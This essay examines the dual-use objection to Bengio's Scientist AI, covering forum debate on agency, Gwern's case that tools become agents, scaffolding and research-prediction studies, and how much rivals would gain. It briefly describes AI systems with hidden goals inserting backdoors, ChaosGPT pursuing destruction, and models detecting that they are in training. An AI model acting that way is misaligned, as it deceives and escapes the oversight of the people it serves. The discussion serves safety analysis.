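When Bengio and colleagues posted the 2025 paper on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Raymond D argued that it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The paper counts a chess program as goal-directed, but not an accurate classifier. Raymond D replied that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that whether it is an agent would then depend only on whether somebody labels its outputs "classifications" or "moves".

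This example is a simple case of the conversion loop. A program runs the classifier on every legal move, plays the move with the best rating, waits for the opponent to move, and repeats. The program plays chess, perhaps very well, without any change to the classifier.

Another commenter went further and said that if you act on the system's advice in any way, it's an agent. Someone objected that whether a model is an agent must depend on how people train it, not how they use it, and that the proposal does not involve training the model on the outcomes of its experiments. A commenter also suggested that the model alone might not be an agent while the model combined with a way of using it was one, and compared this to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules.

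The most careful reply came from Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, who posts as mattmacdermott. He said that he was giving his own version of the case and that the paper's arguments were more representative of Bengio's views. What makes powerful agents worrying, he argued, is that their outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. If people plan to respond differently, the agent has to produce different outputs to get the same result. An oracle's outputs are selected by something like truth, which does not depend on how people respond. (He set aside predictions that make themselves come true.)

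An AI travel adviser that is trying to get a customer to Rome will recommend Paris if it learns that the customer always does the opposite of what it recommends. An oracle that estimates the chance of a delayed flight to Rome would have no reason to change its estimate if it learned the same thing. The dangerous property is choosing answers to bring about an outcome, and an oracle doesn't gain it when someone acts on its answer. The commenter who thought that any use of an oracle makes it an agent was therefore wrong.

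DeepMind (2022) proposed a test that helps to show what each side gets right. It defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes. By this test, the Predictor is not an agent if its training works as intended, because it would give the same answer whatever anyone did with that answer. The booking program is an agent. If the restaurant disconnects its phone, the program's record will show the failed call, the probability for phoning will drop, and the program will use the website. Similarly, Raymond D's classifier isn't an agent, but the program that plays its top-rated moves is.

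Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* distinguishes an agent that can only produce text from an AI that only computes probabilities. The text-only system is still an agent because it chooses whatever text it predicts will have the best effect on its readers. Computing probabilities involves no search for the best thing to do, and step 3 of the loop adds that search.

MacDermott's argument is therefore a good defence of the Predictor, but it does not answer the dual-use objection, as he more or less acknowledges. He accepted that putting an oracle in a feedback loop with its environment could in principle "easily produce dangerous agency", as reinforcement learning over long tasks can. He was much less worried about someone asking the oracle for a plan. The commenter he was answering thought this plausible but not certain.

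MacDermott also described a spectrum of training methods. Near one end is a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second for years, and near the other is a system whose training depends only on its outputs, not on what they cause. Reinforcement learning for language models is somewhere in between. He thought a competent system of the first kind would almost certainly be a powerful agent, while one of the second kind would be much less likely to be. Somebody might be able to turn the second kind into an agent with a bit of scaffolding, but they could also choose not to, which is an important difference.

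It matters whether the people deciding how to use a predictor are careful, but Raymond D wasn't sure that even careful people could easily avoid making an agent. He thought it easy to scaffold one by accident once an oracle's outputs have a consistent effect on the world, with or without a feedback loop. Another commenter pointed out that many people will want to use an oracle in very direct ways, such as asking it what code to put in a robot and then putting that code in. Similarly, a warehouse might automatically buy whatever stock the Predictor rates most likely to raise next month's profit. Its managers would have written steps 2 and 3 of the loop, and the monthly sales figures would supply step 4, even if the managers thought of the system as a forecasting tool.

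### Gwern's case that tools become agents

The proposal to build AI that informs people without acting is older than Scientist AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in the early 2010s, with Google Maps as his example. He described a tool as software that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to the user, whereas an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky was encouraged that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps and choose to display the answer.

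The same description also shows how little separates a tool from an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern accepts that people could build tools but argues that they won't stick with them, for two reasons.

One reason to turn a predictor into an agent is economic. People usually want a task done, not just good advice on how to do it, and having a person approve every step slows the system down. If human approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People also become the weaker partner. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, humans at first added a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. But from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

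The other reason is intelligence. Gwern argues that agents will be better even at prediction, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can pick the most informative data, spend longer on hard problems, look things up and run its own tests. Similarly, a medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear, or assigns more patients to treatments whose effects are still uncertain, can yield more information from the same number of patients than one with a fixed design. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

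The economic reason supports the dual-use objection fairly directly, because it gives ordinary companies a motive to turn the Predictor into an agent. Even a company that is not especially reckless would have this motive if it found that its competitors were faster. Gwern allows that law or fear of disaster may hold some companies back.

The argument about intelligence supports the objection much less. If systems that learn by acting become more intelligent than systems that learn only to predict, a converted Predictor starts at a disadvantage. A developer who wanted the best possible agent would train it through action from the start and might have little use for Scientist AI. Gwern's second reason also counts against premise 1, because it suggests that a non-agentic system will have difficulty matching the leading agents.

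Bengio expects the opposite, that learning what is true will give Scientist AI an advantage, which would also make it an excellent base for an agent. A critic can't easily use both Gwern's whole case and Bengio's optimism. A middle position is that prediction supplies most of the intelligence and a fairly small amount of practice turns it into skilled action. The history of language models fits this quite well. Developers first train them to predict a vast amount of existing text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at doing things. Gwern wrote his essay before the language model GPT-3 came out, and later added that the danger had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be so good at imitating agents after learning only to predict text.

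One LessWrong commenter suggested that training away from real-world outcomes should produce less agency for a given amount of computing power, but may also produce less ability. A developer who must reach a fixed level of ability, for instance to match a rival, would then need more computing power, which could bring back some of the agency. The commenter did not know the net effect, suspected that it might depend on which ability the developer needs, and left open whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

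### World models with planners

Model-based reinforcement learning already builds agents in roughly this way. A system learns a model that predicts the results of actions, and a planner uses the model to decide what to do. This combination can make a powerful agent. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned a model of chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. It chose its moves by searching through the futures that the model predicted, and it played all three games better than any human.

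MuZero is weaker evidence about turning a predictor into an agent, because DeepMind trained its parts together instead of adding a planner to an existing question-answering model. MuZero's model learned from millions of games that the system played against itself, and a second part of the network learned from the same games which moves were worth considering.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem doesn't close this gap, because it shows that a model can be recovered from an agent, not that an agent can be built from a model. The recovery method offers the agent many pairs of alternative goals and uses its choices to infer the probability the agent assigns to each event. The recovered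 model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have such a model.

So a general agent must contain a predictor. The dual-use objection depends on something like the reverse, that people who have a general predictor can easily turn it into an agent, and the theorem does not show this. It does support the narrower point that anyone building a general agent needs a good model of the world, and the Predictor would be one. How much work the Predictor would save them depends on how hard the remaining parts are to build.

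### The agents of 2023

AutoGPT was the first popular test of the loop, in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. It had the model write a list of tasks, choose a command such as a web search, read the result and decide what to do next. The code was simple and free, and thousands of people tried it. The agents were mostly disappointing because they repeated themselves, lost track of what they had done and got sidetracked.

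ChaosGPT was a version of AutoGPT whose anonymous creator gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about powerful weapons and posted threatening messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. It illustrates Bengio's point that turning a predictor into an agent is easy, since one person with no special resources did it within weeks. It also shows how little such an agent can do when the underlying model is weak.

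Unreliability was a large part of the trouble. An agent that cannot recover from its mistakes has to get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish a 100-step task half the time. A model that seems impressive in conversation can fall well short of this. As late as February 2025, a participant in the LessWrong exchange wrote that scaffolding produced only "shitty agents", though "it at least sorta works".

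Agents have improved greatly since 2023, so the failures of that year show only that a loop doesn't make up for a poor model. Scientist AI would be a far better model than GPT-4 if it worked as its designers hope, and it would be especially good at estimating whether a step will succeed, which the early agents did badly. But unlike AutoGPT's model, the Predictor would not have learned to follow instructions.

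### Practice or surrounding code

The strength of the conversion argument depends a lot on why agents improved. Scaffolding, the code around a model, normally leaves the model's internals unchanged, as AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding* explains. If agents improved because of better scaffolding, anyone with the Predictor could copy the code and have a modern agent. If they improved because models were trained on agentic tasks, the Predictor would lack abilities that scaffolding cannot add.

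Some evidence suggests that scaffold code has become less important. The web company Vercel built an agent with 16 specialized tools, then replaced most of them with a plain command line. The agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and it ran 3.5 times as fast. GitHub cut the number of tools for its Copilot agent from more than 40 to 13, and its performance also improved. With a strong enough model, a simple loop seems to be enough. This supports the objection, because it means that writing the scaffold doesn't take rare engineering skill. But the models in these agents had already been trained extensively to use a command line and fix their own errors, which may be why they need little help from the code.

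A cleaner comparison would test the same model with the same code before and after practice. The research group Agentica and the company Together AI did roughly this in 2025 with a coding agent called DeepSWE. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on software tasks. Its success rate on a standard test of real programming problems rose from about 23% to about 42%. The rate reached 59% when they had the agent make several attempts at each problem and used other models and automatic tests to pick the best one.

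In this case practice and selection each added a bit under 20 percentage points. The selection stage is quite close to what a converted Predictor would do, because one component proposes several solutions and another estimates which is most likely to work. A better estimator might have added more. But the result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and the starting model was not a pure predictor, since its developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Nobody has run the most relevant experiment, which is to put a strong predictor with no such training into a loop and compare it with an agent of the same size that has practised.

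It is also unclear how much of what models learn from practice is specific to acting. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from models learning to use longer reasoning well. The Predictor might get some of this benefit from the Explainer, which lets it work through a question before answering. Other skills look harder to replace, such as noticing that an earlier step has gone wrong, or knowing when to stop planning and try something. A program could query the Predictor about each of these ("has the last step failed?"), but somebody has to write the program to do this at the right moments, and each query takes time.

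Raymond D gave a reason to think the Predictor would know a good deal about acting anyway. A system that learns to predict agents over long periods has to learn how agents achieve their goals. He mentioned decision transformers, models that learn to predict the actions in recordings of other agents. If a decision transformer is given a high target score, it predicts the actions of an agent that reaches such a score, and somebody can then carry out those actions. Scientist AI's training data would likewise be full of people pursuing goals and describing how they did it, although the Predictor would have to infer the parts that nobody writes down.

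If watching is not enough, a developer can also train the proposer through practice. This requires environments where an agent can attempt tasks and get a reliable score, and good ones are hard to make. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expected AI systems to help people considerably in building mediocre environments, but to struggle to build high-quality ones mostly by themselves. Models have improved since that assessment. The Predictor could replace some environments by predicting what would happen after each action, as it would for the experiment generator, and the proposer could practise on those predictions. This would take much more work than writing a loop, as well as many queries, and the proposer would learn to exploit any mistakes in the Predictor's answers.

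A crude conversion therefore looks easy. Combining a very capable Predictor with a downloaded language model that proposes actions would probably produce a useful agent for tasks where each step is easy to describe and the consequences are easy to check. An agent that has practised would probably still do better on long, unpredictable tasks. It may also need less time and computing power, since it can choose an action directly, while the converted system has to assess hundreds of plans. A developer with plenty of either might not mind the difference.

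In a forum discussion, the AI safety researcher David Krueger suggested that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and other training that seems designed to induce agency probably won't get agents for a long time. Ucar, in *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, thought that simple scaffolding could make a hypothetical perfect oracle highly agentic. If people put a lot of effort into powerful oracles, he wrote, they must assume that agents will follow shortly, because "Someone will make them, even if you do not." Krueger agreed that someone else would get agents, but said the careful developer still wouldn't for a long time.

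## Using a predictor to speed up research on agents

A developer who prefers an agent that has learned through practice can still get help from the Predictor. The developer would train the agent separately, with reinforcement learning, and query the Predictor about which tasks to use, how to score them, and whether a new method is worth trying. The finished agent would contain no part of the Predictor, so it would not have to wait for the Predictor to compute hundreds of probabilities before acting.

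The other route in premise 2 is research acceleration, where people use the predictor to speed up their research on agents. They wouldn't need a workaround, because LawZero wants scientists to use the system in much the same way.

### The research cycle

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Scientist AI forms several theories that could explain the existing data and assigns each a probability. The experiment generator proposes experiments that should help distinguish the theories. People carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

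The generator favours experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all theories,

where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy falls to 0 once one of them is certain. The expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

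Suppose an agent keeps failing at long tasks, and its developer has two equally likely theories. Either the agent forgets what it has done, or it doesn't notice its mistakes. Giving the agent a better memory has a 90% chance of helping if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. If the memory helps, the probability of the forgetting theory rises to 90%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 10%. The entropy drops from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits in both cases, so the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits.

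The developer could instead train the agent for twice as long, which might have an 80% chance of improving it under either theory. This experiment has no information gain, because both theories predict the same chance of success, but it is more likely to produce a better agent.

Working out the gain exactly for every possible experiment would take too long, so the paper proposes training another network to estimate it from the generator's imagined experiments, each of which takes one theory to be true. For each experiment, the network learns to predict

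log₂ [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)].

In the memory example, this is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, when the result fits the theory, and about −2.32 bits when it doesn't. The average is still 0.53 bits.

Machine learning suits this cycle unusually well because its experiments run on computers and most of the results are numbers. A developer could also skip the theories and ask the Predictor about the result, for example the probability that method A will raise an agent's success rate more than method B. This would be faster, but understanding why agents fail helps with choosing the next method, so a developer with more time would probably do some of both.

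### How much time good predictions save

Suppose a developer has 100 possible training methods, of which 5 work. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Testing them in random order takes an average of 20 runs per success. If the Predictor's ten highest-rated methods include 3 of the 5, a developer who tests only those ten needs 10/3 ≈ 3.3 runs per success, one-sixth as many.

The rest of the project takes as long as before. If running experiments used to take 40% of the time, the project now takes

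0.6 + 0.4/6 ≈ 0.67

of its original length, so it goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even a perfect Predictor, which made every run a success, would only make it about 1.6 times faster. The saving depends heavily on how much of the time goes on experiments:

| Share of time spent running experiments | Speed-up with 3.3 runs per success | Speed-up with 1 run per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
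| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 6.9 |

The share of research time spent running experiments may well be rising. Two recent papers, from Meta and Amazon, start from the observation that AI research agents can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. If agents do most of the thinking and coding, experiments take up more of the remaining time, so a good Predictor saves more time.

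A developer could also use the Predictor to find more working methods instead of finishing sooner. With 1,000 candidates of the same quality and an equally good Predictor, testing the 100 highest-rated would find 30 that work, compared with about 5 from testing 100 at random.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Language models can already do some of this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and recorded which idea in each pair had done better on most of the paper's tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it summaries of related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

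The fine-tuned model picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as chance, even when given the same summaries. Training the model to write out its reasoning first didn't help. The improvement came from learning directly from recorded results, which is encouraging for a system like the Predictor.

The researchers also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Groups of five experts voted on each pair and were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. The difference was only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, so the result doesn't show that the system has better judgment than a researcher who has thought about an idea for a week. The system was right 63.6% of the time on a set of 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not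 have seen before.

Even this modest accuracy could be useful. Accuracy here means the chance that the Predictor rates a working method above one that fails, and the estimates below assume that its ratings of the two groups form bell curves of equal width. In the example of 100 methods, an accuracy of 64% puts about one of the five working methods in the top ten, while ten methods chosen at random would include 0.5 on average. That halves the number of runs per success and makes the whole project about 1.3 times faster. An accuracy of 77% makes it about 1.4 times faster, and the original figure of 1.5 requires about 88%.

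The fine-tuned model that made this system's predictions was not an agent, since it only chose between two descriptions. A separate search agent looked for relevant papers but ran no experiments.

### Predictors inside research agents

Predicting well on a test doesn't guarantee faster research. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat leading models at comparing research ideas. They suggested using such models to reward research agents for good ideas, but did not measure how much this would help in practice.

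*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a predictor on an agent's research. The agent writes machine learning code, runs it, and tries to improve on the result. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, a language model compared them in pairs until one was left, and the agent ran only that one. The researchers tested this on 20 tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each attempt.

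The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The agent also reached its old final score 1.61 times faster, in 14.88 hours. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and chose between them, so the improvement didn't come from adding a stronger model.

The speed-up sounds more impressive than the rise in the score because scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. A randomly chosen attempt with the predictor beat one without it about 59% of the time, with a confidence interval that extended almost down to 50%. There was also limited room for improvement, since running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, even ignoring the extra time.

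Foster and colleagues also tried a version that could run small pilot experiments before choosing. It is an agent, since it writes code, runs it and decides what to try next. It raised the score further, to 0.729, but took slightly longer to reach the old final score because the pilots took time. The version that only made predictions therefore got 60% of the improvement without taking any actions. This supports the objection's claim that a pure predictor can speed up research, and Gwern's claim that a system does better when it can gather its own information.

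*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions that look more like what Scientist AI would provide. Their model reads a description of a training setup and a proposed change, and predicts how much the change will improve the result. They tested it on records of 2,653 experiments, which had used 171,862 GPU-hours, or nearly 20 years on a single GPU.

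With Claude Opus 5 as the model, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 across five setups, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the model could also read records of earlier experiments on the same setup. Records from other setups also helped, but less. In a simulated project limited to 24 experiments over eight rounds, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger when the model had records from the same setup than when it had none.

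One of the setups used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write code, which is also an important part of training coding agents. The predictor had records of only 34 earlier experiments to learn from. When it picked 3 changes out of 16, its best pick fell short of the best available by an average of 0.83 percentage points, compared with 2.20 points without the records and 4.16 with random picks. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that predictions can help people build agents.

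### Learning from experiments without acting

Some critics doubt that Scientist AI could do much science. Correlations don't by themselves show what causes what, and a system that never acts can't run an experiment to find out. On this view, Scientist AI would mostly organize causal knowledge that people had already written down.

In the research cycle, though, people act on the system's behalf and give it the results. LawZero's rule on training permits new observations to train only a later Predictor, but the cycle doesn't have to wait for one, because a user can put last week's results into the context of today's question. Wang and colleagues did essentially that, and their model's predictions improved without any change to its weights.

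The records helped more than a better model did. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on one setup, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Giving Claude Opus 5 much more time to reason had only a small effect. Companies keep many of their results private, so a Predictor trained on published papers might know less about training agents than its general intelligence would suggest, though a company could supply its own results.

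In one case from the study, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would improve a setup, because similar changes had helped in other experiments. The variant made the setup worse, and the language model predicted this result almost exactly, even without records. The comparison with those other experiments was misleading because the setup already used Muon. One example doesn't show that the model understands causes in general, but a critic might expect only a system that acts to make this sort of distinction.

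### What predictions leave undone

A good prediction can save a developer from running a bad experiment, but it doesn't lower the cost of the remaining experiments. Anyone who wants to build a leading agent still has to pay for its final training run. The Predictor also needs computing power, especially when it uses the Explainer to work through a question.

Another risk is that a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had between 100 and 200 million parameters, far fewer than a leading agent. Foster and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their pilot experiments, which were less reliable when they used only part of the data or left out the learning-rate schedule.

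A developer also has to turn a promising method into working code, build tasks for the agent to practise on, and find out why training crashed. The Predictor can estimate whether a proposed repair will work, but someone else has to propose it. This limit is becoming less important for developers with access to coding agents, which already do a lot of this engineering.

Validation may be harder to speed up. A developer who tries ten methods and keeps the one with the best score will sometimes pick the luckiest method rather than the best. Checking that an agent can manage a project for a month takes a month, unless the developer trusts a shorter test. The developer could ask the Predictor whether the new agent is really better, but if the Predictor wrongly predicted that a method would work, it might make the same mistake when evaluating the result.

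These limits do not prevent a predictor from speeding up research. A speed-up of 1.5 times would shorten a two-year project by eight months, which could matter a great deal in a race. However, all of this evidence comes from ordinary language models, so it does not show how much of the saving would be due to Scientist AI.

### When the honest answer is to build an agent

Someone with no interest in AI research might still get advice to build an agent. One critic of the proposal imagines asking Scientist AI, "How can cancer be cured?" The answer would be a sequence of steps, one of which could be to build an AI agent that finds the cure.

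The Predictor takes statements instead of open questions, so the Scaffold would have to supply candidate plans and query the Predictor about each. Suppose the chance of curing a particular cancer within ten years is 5% if research continues as it is, 15% with a much larger programme of clinical trials, and 40% if people build a superintelligent agent and give it a laboratory. If these estimates are right, an honest system has to rate the third plan highest, even without a hidden preference for agents, because the question was only about curing cancer.

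The user could ask for plans that don't involve autonomous AI, or ask what else each plan would cause. Both requests would help, but the user has to think of them. When the user doesn't, the guardrail should catch the problem in some cases. But it measures only the harm an answer would add, and one more recommendation to build a superintelligent agent might add very little when several companies are already trying to build one.

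The cancer example shows that an honest predictor can still produce dangerous plans. It is a fairly weak argument about research acceleration, because developers of agents already know that agents would be useful. They need to know which of their hundred training methods will work, and an answer to that question looks much less dangerous.

### Whether safety research would gain more

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They think this work needs an AI that people can trust. An agent with its own goals might propose code with a back door that its users can't detect, and so get them to build something that serves those goals.

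On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio asked AI companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation of AI systems. An honest Predictor would be a much more trustworthy adviser, but this would also remove one reason for a company to hesitate before using AI to design its own successors.

The effect on the balance between safety and capability depends partly on what Scientist AI finds. If it found strong reasons to think that safe superintelligent agents were impossible, that would strengthen the case for not building any and be of little use to someone trying to build one. If it found a workable design, the design would also contain a lot of information about how to make an agent superintelligent. A reckless developer could copy that part and leave out the safeguards, unless the agent couldn't work without them.

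According to the paper, humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, which could appear if hostile actors turned a non-agentic AI into an agent. Part of the motivation for this research is therefore the same danger that the dual-use objection describes.

Capability research also has an advantage over safety research because its results are often easier to measure. Wen, Foster, Wang and their colleagues all relied on experiments with a clear score. Many important safety questions have no such score, especially those about AI systems that don't exist yet.

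Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that preference 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Other experienced researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort.

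These results are limited evidence about the Predictor. The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. The researchers' initial preferences agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so even an excellent judge of research might not score very well. Some of the models' errors also look like a side effect of learning to follow instructions, which the Predictor would not do. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

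Models without special training also did badly on the test by Wen and colleagues, but fine-tuning on thousands of known results raised their accuracy. The same approach might work for safety research, but nobody has thousands of results about which proposals made superintelligent agents safe. An honest Predictor would have to give uncertain answers to many questions about which proposals would work, though it could still be fairly confident about which training method would raise an agent's score.

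Progress on some safety problems can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods and data. According to Anthropic, the agents found improvements for all ten problems without making the models less capable. For deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers' methods. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had experimented on.

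*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier project that had similar success with agents that studied how to train a strong model using a weaker one as supervisor. In both projects the agents ran their own experiments, so the results don't show what a pure predictor could do. A Predictor might help such agents choose experiments, as one did for Foster and colleagues' research agent, but it could do the same for agents working on capabilities.

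*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. An honest Predictor would remove the risk of sabotage and should report when the evidence is weak, but it could still make mistakes. A developer can check a predicted test score by running the test, but mistakes in an argument that a future agent is safe are harder to notice.

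Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their methods are dual use. Better predictions could speed up safety research, but could "equally accelerate capability development". Even if both sped up equally, the result would not be neutral.

Suppose dangerous agents are six years away and a reliable way of controlling them is nine years away, which leaves a three-year gap. If both kinds of research go 1.5 times faster, the dangerous agents arrive in four years and the control method in six. The gap shrinks to two years, but it starts two years sooner, so governments have less time to prepare. If safety research goes only 1.2 times faster while research on agents still goes 1.5 times faster, the gap grows to three and a half years. Safety research would have to go 2.25 times faster to close the gap.

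LawZero could shift the balance towards safety by helping safety researchers more than anyone else. The published evidence gives little reason to expect that shift without deliberate effort, because predictions have so far worked best for things that are easy to score.

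## How much other developers would gain

The counterfactual gain compares the world with Scientist AI to the world without it. If an unrestricted agent of a certain ability would arrive in 24 months without Scientist AI and in 21 months with it, the gain is 24 − 21 = 3 months. (One could also fix the date and ask how much better the agent would be by then, but months are easier to work with.)

How much other developers would gain from the Predictor depends on what they could use instead. If experiments take up 40% of a 24-month project, a very good predictor of their results can cut the project to about 16 months, a gain of eight months over having no predictor. But an ordinary language model fine-tuned on past results, like the one that Wen and colleagues tested, would already cut it to about 17. A developer who could make or buy such a model would gain only about a month from the Predictor.

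It also matters which developers gain. For example, three developers might be on track to finish unrestricted agents in 24, 30 and 36 months. If Scientist AI didn't help the leader but let the other two finish in 25 and 27 months, the first dangerous agent would arrive no sooner. But by month 27, governments would have to deal with three developers that have such agents instead of one.

A rival may also never get hold of anything useful, which lowers the expected gain. If a theft would save six months but has only a 20% chance of happening, the expected gain is 1.2 months. Adding up the gains from different channels would overstate the total, because somebody with a stolen copy of the Predictor has little use for a paper on how to train one.

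### Methods and weights

Bengio and colleagues have published how LawZero intends to train the Predictor, including what the training objective must do, how the Explainer fits in, and a sketch of how to split the objective into two parts. One part scores the network's explanations of existing data and the other scores its predictions about the future, with a block that stops errors in the second part from changing the explanations. A rival would still have to work out how to contextualize data, do it for an enormous amount of text, and pay for the training run.

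A rival developer could use the Scientist AI training method but leave out the parts that serve only safety. For instance, it could train a network on contextualized data for accuracy, then use reinforcement learning to make it pursue goals. But nobody has yet shown that the method produces a better model than standard training does, so a rival has little reason to try.

A successful demonstration would change that, and LawZero wants to provide one. At the 2025 launch, Bengio said the point was to demonstrate the method and so persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund training at the scale of the leading models (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Evidence strong enough to persuade a careful lab would probably persuade a careless one too. The careless lab would still have to do the work, but it would know that the work was likely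 to succeed.

A copy of the weights would save a rival the whole cost of training, but the rival would still need computers to run the network, code for the loop, and something to propose actions. How much it gained would depend on the version. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start with open-source models and scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. The 2025 Scientist AI paper has a similar short-term plan to adapt existing language models into guardrails that write short explanations of the risks they find. A rival that stole one of these early versions would mainly gain LawZero's fine-tuning, since most of the model would already be free to download.

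The Predictor that LawZero hopes to train from scratch would be far more valuable, because nobody else would have anything quite like it. But a stolen copy would stay as it was when it was taken, while other models improved. A public release would give the same advantage to everyone at once, including people who could never have stolen it.

### Training on the answers

A rival that could only send queries to the Predictor might train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. It would write many statements, collect the Predictor's probability for each, and train its model to give the same probabilities.

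Probabilities are unusually good material for this. To estimate a 70% chance of success from records of what happened, with a standard error of five percentage points, one needs about

0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84

comparable cases. An accurate Predictor would supply the same number in one answer. Explanations might be worth even more, since the rival's model could learn from the reasons as well as the result. LawZero wants the system's predictions to be transparent so that people can check them, and every explanation it shows to an honest user would also be a good training example for somebody else.

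Bengio and colleagues themselves propose distillation for a different purpose. They suggest using a powerful Scientist AI to train narrow ones that know only one field of science but inherit some of its ability to generalize. If that works for chemistry, a rival could try the same method to make a narrow model that specializes in training agents.

To copy the predictor, the rival would have to supply the questions, a network to train and the computing power. The copy would be most reliable on questions like the ones the rival had asked, and might do badly on others. If the rival started from an existing language model, the argument that the original is safe would also no longer apply to the copy. A developer of unrestricted agents might not care, but it should, because the copy could have hidden goals that the original lacked.

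### Partners and published discoveries

A company that used the Predictor as a guardrail would mostly receive verdicts on its own agent's actions. But Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to help train the agent by evaluating how it behaves, suggesting changes, creating artificial stress tests and flagging dangerous edge cases. That would help make the agent more reliable as well as safer. The company would already have the agent, the staff and the computers, so it would need very little else to use this help.

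A guardrail restricts an agent, but the company could remove the guardrail later, and the agent would keep whatever it had learned. Customers who trust the guardrail would also buy more agents, and the company could spend the money on training better ones.

The 2025 paper suggests that strong guarantees for a general agent may depend on how developers build the agent, and that a good starting point would be a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails against harm and loopholes. A rival would gain more from stealing that agent than from stealing the Predictor, because competent developers would already have done the conversion.

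Rivals could use published discoveries without access to the system. How much a discovery would help them depends on its subject. A new cancer drug would not help them build agents, while a method that let agents learn twice as much from the same practice would help every developer. Developers would still need engineers and computing power to use the method, so the companies with the most computing power would usually gain the most.

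A discovery about AI may be of little use to a rival, as some of LawZero's own research shows. In one study listed on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers masked part of language models' internal activity at a particular sentence, or added random noise to it, and then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. Since some developers use masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it was in training. This matters to anyone testing whether models behave well only while being trained or tested, but it is hard to see how it would help somebody build an agent faster.

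### Why usefulness and gain tend to rise together

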